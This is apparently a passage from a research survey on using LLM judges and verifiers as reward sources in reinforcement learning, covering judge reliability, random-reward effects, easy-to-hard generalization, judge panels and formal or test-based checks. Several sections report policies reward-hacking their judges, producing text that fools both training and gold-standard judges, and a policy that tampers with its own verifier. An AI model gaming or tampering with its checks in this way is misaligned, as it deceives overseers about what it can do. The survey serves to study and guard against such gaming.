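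A judge's agreement with the frontier models, measured by F1, did not reliably predict how well it would train a policy. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76, but training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen3 8B made the policy worse than it was at the start. One reason may be that F1 counts every requirement equally, whereas training depends on how the weighted total ranks the answers in a group.

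The judges this study calls "cheap" were not necessarily near chance. The weakest of the 12, LFM2 24B, had an F1 of 0.54 on those questions. When trained with it, the largest policy still improved a little, but the smallest ended well below its starting score. AI models also did the final scoring, so any bias they share with the training judges could make the policies look better than they are.

#### Policies that fool the judge

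In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how serious this problem can be. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, and then used those judges to train policies on general requests.

Every judge that scored without reasoning led to reward hacking. The policies earned nearly perfect scores from the training judge while their scores from the gold standard eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

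Policies trained with judges that reasoned first learned to produce text that both the judge and the gold standard wrongly rated highly, so the problem seemed solved until Liu and colleagues read the answers. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also overrated this text. On a creative writing test with GPT-4.1 as judge, a policy based on the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.6%, behind o3 but ahead of several much stronger models. Rewriting the gold standard's instructions to target the trick did not stop it.

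The judges' test scores did not predict reward hacking. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge given a list of criteria agreed with the gold standard slightly better than an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.90 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet the gold standard's ratings fell only for policies trained with the non-reasoning judge. In a smaller experiment, policies also hacked pairwise judges with accuracies of 90.0% and 94.8%.

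In 5 of 10 mathematics training runs described in *Checking the Checkers*, the policy found answers that its judge wrongly accepted, and the runs collapsed as a result. Training the judge to reject known examples of these answers prevented the collapses, but a new search found others that the improved judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

### How a verifier's errors change during training

A judge's accuracy before training is measured on answers that the policy may soon stop giving. Training favours whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers, so mistakes can make up a growing share of the judge's approvals.

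*Checking the Checkers* reports that in one medical study with a weak judge, the share of newly credited requirements that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. It also describes a study that used the policy's own majority answer as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that on science questions, a policy rewarded this way learned to make its samples agree with each other, even when its own working had reached a different, correct answer.

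Reward errors do not always grow during training. Zhang's faulty Python test suites raised the training reward by 8.37 points without changing accuracy on new problems, and the amount of wrongly accepted code did not increase over 800 steps. The policy apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that policies may also become too capable for a judge to evaluate reliably, even without exploiting it. According to the survey, no one has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

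Drift makes it hard to know when to stop training. The policy that Plesner and colleagues trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge performed best at step 39, but this was visible only in the real unit tests. The judge's scores alone would have shown steady progress.

### Why did random rewards improve some models?

Rewards that carry no information should teach a model nothing. Yet Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations:

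- **Clipping.** Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's limit on the size of each update creates a slight bias towards what the model already tends to do. In Qwen's case that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.
- **Contamination.** Qwen may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On a new test without this problem, only correct rewards produced stable gains.
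- **Model strength.** Other researchers calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. In their view, strong models benefit more, whatever their family.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports a version of the last explanation. It finds that models tolerate bad rewards on tasks that already suit their abilities, and that contamination alone does not explain the pattern. Both models in that comparison improved on some logic tasks with random rewards.

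Zhu and Kang obtained the opposite result when they used a random whole number as the answer key for each problem. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because random rewards go to good and bad answers alike, while a random answer key marks almost every answer wrong, including nearly all correct ones, and rewards the occasional answer that happens to match.

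The dispute remains open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules. For now, a rise in a Qwen model's MATH-500 score is poor evidence that the model learned anything from a judge. The survey recommends comparing such results with those from training on random rewards and on rewards for format alone, using tests published after the model.

### What is known about hard prompts?

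Very little of this evidence concerns prompts that are hard for both the policy and the judge. The closest is a small experiment by Plesner and colleagues on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. They trained Qwen3 8B on 250 questions, reversing the rewards for a random share of groups, and tested it on 198 others.

| Training | Best score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0 |
| Correct rewards | 60.0 |
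| 5% of groups reversed | 60.4 |
| 30% of groups reversed | 60.3 |

Random errors in the rewards made no visible difference, but training improved the score by only about 12 questions, and each setting had only one run. The model could already answer more than half of the questions before training, so they were not especially hard for it, though they were hard for most people.

The error rates were also lower than those of a near-chance judge. Reversing 30% of groups corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 70%. Matching the accuracy of 2024 reward models on GPQA pairs would mean reversing 41% to 47%. Plesner and colleagues did not test that range on GPQA, and in their programming experiment performance began to drop sharply in that range.

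Other results suggest that unreliable rewards do more harm on hard problems. In Zhu and Kang's comparison of error rates, training on entirely wrong labels lowered scores by 11.4 points on AIME, the hardest of their tests, and by just under 9 points on MATH-500 and AMC. The model's AIME solutions also shrank from 1,343 to 932 tokens on average, so it may have been doing less of the long reasoning that such problems need.

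*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* tested its policies on hard questions but kept those questions out of training. Its good results on them show that what the policies learned from easier questions carried over, but not that cheap judges can supply useful rewards on hard questions.

Two findings give reason to expect worse results when hard prompts do enter training. One of the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a policy able to tamper with its own verifier is most likely to end up cheating if honest work rarely earns a reward.

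None of these experiments trained a policy on expert-hard problems it seldom solves, using a near-chance judge without a reference answer, and then checked the results against a trusted answer key. In the wider literature, 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters.

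## Can supervision reach problems that the supervisor cannot judge?

Supervision can reach such problems to some extent. Verifiers trained on easy problems keep part of their ability on harder ones, though their accuracy tends to fall as the gap in difficulty widens. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can replace at most half of the expert labels an evaluation needs. Adding more judges helps less than expected because they make the same mistakes. A small amount of outside verification can make up for much of this shortfall, but it isn't available for some hard tasks.

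### Training on easy problems and judging hard ones

The argument that supervision can reach problems the supervisor cannot judge has three premises: checking takes less ability than solving, a verifier that learned from easy problems stays accurate on hard ones, and its verdicts are good enough to improve a policy on those hard problems. The first premise holds for some tasks. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* proves that a model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a fixed margin without being able to produce correct answers efficiently. The proof does not show that training on easy problems will produce such a verifier.

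*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested the other two premises on MATH, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels. The study used solutions and answers only for levels 1 to 3, and treated levels 4 and 5 as problems nobody could mark. Reward models trained on the easy levels helped with the hard ones in two ways.

In the first, a policy sampled many solutions, and each solution's vote for its final answer counted in proportion to its score from the reward model. This beat a plain majority vote, by a larger margin on the hard levels.

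The second used the reward model's scores to train policies, with either PPO or iterative DPO. The table shows the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter policies that started from two sets of easy solutions.

| Starting data | Further training | Levels 1–3 (%) | Levels 4–5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | none | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| PRM800K | PPO, all questions | 45.4 | 14.9 |
| MetaMath | none | 44.1 | 14.9 |
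| MetaMath | PPO, all questions | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| MetaMath | iterative DPO, easy questions | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| MetaMath | iterative DPO, all questions | 49.6 | 10.7 |

The best policies reached 34.0% over all levels, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on every level. But most of the improvement came on the easy problems. On the hard ones, PPO added 2.7 and 1.1 points, or about seven and three problems out of roughly 260. The last two rows are the most direct test of the third premise, because they differ only in whether training included hard questions scored by the reward model. Adding those questions lowered accuracy on the hard levels below its starting point.

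The hard levels were also not far beyond the ability of a policy trained only on easy solutions. On PRM800K, that policy scored 19.8% over all levels, compared with 20.6% for one trained on solutions from every level.

The results for code were similar. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on introductory programming problems and had it choose among 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter model. The share of interview-level problems solved rose from 3.3% with a single program to 10.7%, and the share of competition problems from 0% to 3%.

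### How far does easy training carry?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked a related question about models that answer questions, not models that judge answers. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model gets from easy data:

supervision gap recovered = (accuracy with easy data − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard data − accuracy with none)

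If a model scores 50% on hard test questions without training data, 60% with hard data and 58% with easy data, the easy data recovers 80% of the gap. On four sets of science, trivia and mathematics questions, Llama 2 70B usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, often from about ten easy examples in its prompt.

Ten school questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that the easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. If so, easy supervision can help with hard problems only when the model already has the ability to solve them. The recovery also shrank as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions widened. For college-level science and technology questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

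Easy data can even work better than hard data when experts make mistakes. In one comparison, training on easy questions with 10% of labels wrong gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions with 20% of labels wrong.

Later work was less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, and divided each dataset into ten levels. They trained seven models on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighbouring levels, and when the gap between the training and test levels was wide enough, it sometimes made a model worse. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning on five levels. Models trained on easier levels did not generalize to harder ones, while those trained on the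 two hardest levels did best overall.

Part of the conflict comes from how difficulty is defined. Kordi and colleagues found that school grade and other human measures of difficulty had little relation to how hard problems were for models, so the step from third grade to college may be smaller for a model than for a person. Difficulty for people is the relevant measure if the worry is that people can't label the data, but difficulty for models matters more if the supervisor is a language model. The models also differed. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, so further training may have had less ability left to bring out.

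#### Verifiers on harder mathematics

For verifiers, the best evidence comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*. Each of its 3,400 cases is a step-by-step solution, and the verifier must find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) lists these scores for two process reward models, which mark each step of a solution:

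| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |

Skywork's verifier was far ahead on grade-school problems and slightly behind on the two olympiad sets. Some of the drop may come from longer solutions, which give a verifier more steps to check for the first error. Flawed solutions averaged 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 8.6 on Omni-MATH.

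The drop also depends on the training data. Zheng and colleagues got better results from a verifier trained on human step labels than from the existing process reward models. In the 2025 comparison, a small verifier trained only on MATH beat Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on both olympiad sets but scored slightly lower on average.

JudgeBench gives weaker evidence that specialized training can help a judge assess harder problems. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.3%, against 40.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was built from. But two-order scoring may explain much of that gap. If all of Llama's failures were contradictory verdicts in the two orders, its single-order accuracy would be about 70%, higher than the reward model's.

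### A verifier that labels harder problems for itself

The most ambitious attempt so far has a verifier help produce its own harder training data. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had marked 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new labels. An automatic procedure supplied them:

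1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. When an analysis reports a flaw, other runs check whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped.

The procedure relies on the observations that repeated attempts are more likely to catch a flaw and that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Experts graded the final proofs and found that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition.

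This is good evidence that a verifier can help a model improve on problems harder than the ones experts labelled. But it doesn't separate the effect of the automatic labels from that of the expert labels. Shao and colleagues report that the two agreed well but give no error rate. Another weakness is that if every run in step 4 misses the same error, the flawed proof enters the training data as a correct one.

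*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also reports gains without reference answers. A policy trained on hard-to-verify problems with rewards from a language model scored 43.41, compared with 41.18 when the same method used easy-to-verify problems. Training on the easy-to-verify problems with a conventional verifier and reference answers gave 39.63. "Easy to verify" means roughly that a rule-based program can compare the answers, so a good judge might still be able to assess answers to the hard-to-verify problems.

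### Why a weak judge cannot replace true labels

The sceptical case starts with a developer who wants to know what share of a new model's answers are correct, but can pay experts to check only a few. The developer can also get cheap verdicts on thousands of other answers from an AI judge, but the new model may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, its verdicts can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

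Let s be the true label of an answer and v the judge's verdict, each 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A small set of answers has both, and a much larger set has only verdicts. A standard way to remove the judge's bias is

estimate = average of v on the large set + average of (s − v) on the small set

The first term may be too high or too low. The second measures that bias and corrects it. More verdicts make the first term more precise, but only more true labels can improve the second. Dorner and colleagues show that an optimally weighted version of this estimate is the best that any unbiased method can do when it treats the judge as a black box. Compared with using the true labels alone, it multiplies their effective number by at most

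1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between s and v. The main theorem says that ρ² is at most ½ if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model is. The effective number of labels can then at most double, however many verdicts the judge gives.

Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. In the best case, all the judge's mistakes are false rejections, so it rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of correct ones, 20% of all answers in total. The formula then gives ρ² = 0.44, which makes 1,000 true labels worth 1,800. If the judge's mistakes are split evenly between false rejections and false acceptances, the same 1,000 labels are worth only 1,250.

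A near-chance judge is much less useful. If it accepts 55% of correct answers and 45% of incorrect ones, and the model is right half the time, ρ² is 0.01. Unlimited verdicts from this judge then help about as much as having 1% more labels.

The limit also applies to models that fail most of the time, because swapping "correct" and "incorrect" does not change the correlation. If a model gets 80% of its answers wrong, a judge that rejects every answer is right 80% of the time. Any judge that is no more accurate than that can at best double the value of the labels.

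Without true labels, a weaker judge can reverse a ranking. As described earlier, a judge that grades models against its own answers underrates more accurate models. If the questions are yes-or-no and every model is right wherever the judge is right, the best model gets the lowest score.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU questions and on MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbot answers. The gain was below two in almost every case, and often well below two on MMLU. The clear exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities increased the gain, but it stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

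The theorem applies to estimating a model's average accuracy, not to choosing among answers or training a policy. It allows larger savings when judging is much easier than solving or when a specialized evaluator is more accurate than the model. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on savings rises to four.

It also covers only unbiased estimates. Shen and colleagues estimate a judge's error rates within plausible limits, accepting a little bias in exchange for less noise. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't group the answers. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels. This helps when labels are scarce,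 but the method still needs some.

### Does a panel of judges help?

Several judges could in principle do what one can't. If nine judges are each right 68% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right far more often than any one of them. Real judges often fail on the same items. With an average correlation of r between their errors, n judges carry about as much information as

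n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, is the source of the finding, mentioned earlier, that nine frontier judges were worth about two votes. The nine models came from seven families and decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6.

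The panel of nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two similar datasets the best member beat the panel. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even with access to the right answers.

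Newer judges were more accurate but no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. Adjusting for how hard each pair was for weaker models barely changed the correlation between frontier models' errors.

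Weaker judges can add independent information. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective number of independent votes from 1.88 to 3.83. The panel's majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5% of pairs, but a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. The effective number of votes is a poor guide to accuracy because it doesn't measure how good each vote is.

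Panels of judges can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping. Together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat each judge on its own. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family was worth more than adding a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among frontier judges.

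None of these three studies used expert-hard questions. If every judge on a panel lacks the same fact, adding votes won't fill the gap, and unanimity may only make the wrong verdict look more reliable. Even on Kohli's ordinary sentences, unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time.

### How much does a little true verification recover?

The best evidence comes from training in which a policy's own majority answer serves as the answer key. In one study described in *Checking the Checkers*, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority is wrong, most other wrong answers don't match it, so the policy rightly gets no reward for them. But the correct answer also gets no reward and may gradually disappear. Across three models in another study, 21.6% of problems were lost in this way and only 0.7% were newly learned,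 while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

Outside checks can prevent much of this damage.

#### Formal proof

Lean is a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. One method covered by *Checking the Checkers* translates the policy's majority answer into Lean and requires a proof before using it as the answer key. For one of three models, the average score on nine benchmarks was 35.40 with this method and 35.56 with training on the true answers, and the results for the other two were similar. The proofs therefore provided almost all of the benefit of a true answer key without access to one.

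Unlike an LLM judge, the checker doesn't get less reliable as proofs get harder. But it certifies only the formal statement, which may not match the original question, so someone still has to judge whether the translation is faithful. Partly because of such mismatches, only 84.5% of the answers the method accepted were right. An audit of five formal benchmarks reported 4,833 possible defects, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove.

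#### Running code and other tools

Programs can be checked independently by running them. Plesner and colleagues trained a much better policy with real tests than with a small judge that only read the code.

Tests can miss errors too. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which using 80 times as many tests on a well-known set of programming problems lowered measured success rates by up to 19% to 29%. Having a model write the missing tests can introduce new errors. In one audit, 61.9% of the new tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the correct solution.

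An unreliable tool check can still help if it influences the majority vote without deciding it. In another study, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-using verifier accepted were correct. Giving those answers extra weight in the majority vote beat ordinary majority-vote training for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the verifier rejected made the results worse.

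#### A few expert labels

In one study of self-labelled training, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the 20% was picked at random. The choice matters because a label adds little where the majority answer is already right.

These results come mostly from mathematics problems with definite answers. Where experts must write a rubric instead, a better judge does not correct a poor rubric. In the medical study that *Checking the Checkers* describes, judges that compared answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained with a strong judge on 78.4% of prompts.

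### Tasks that none of these checks reach

Testing requires a program that runs, checking a claim in Lean requires a formal statement of it, and expert labels require an expert who can tell right from wrong. A legal argument, a research plan or a forecast for the next decade may have no program to run or formal statement to check, and experts may disagree about it. An experiment could settle some scientific questions, but it may take too long or cost too much to provide a training reward.

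Expert labels become less reliable even while experts can still provide them. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise. The annotators only had to find errors in solutions to competition problems, but they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Even then, the researchers had to drop about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed, with up to five labeling each solution.

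A correct final answer is also weaker evidence of sound reasoning when problems are harder. Among solutions with a correct final answer, experts found a faulty step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, and grading with an answer key would reward these flawed solutions too.

Researchers need reliable labels to measure whether supervision on easy problems worked on hard ones, so they leave out the problems that nobody can label. Hase and colleagues say their results may not hold for unsolved scientific questions. The hard problems in Sun and colleagues' experiments were hard for the models, but the researchers already had the answers.
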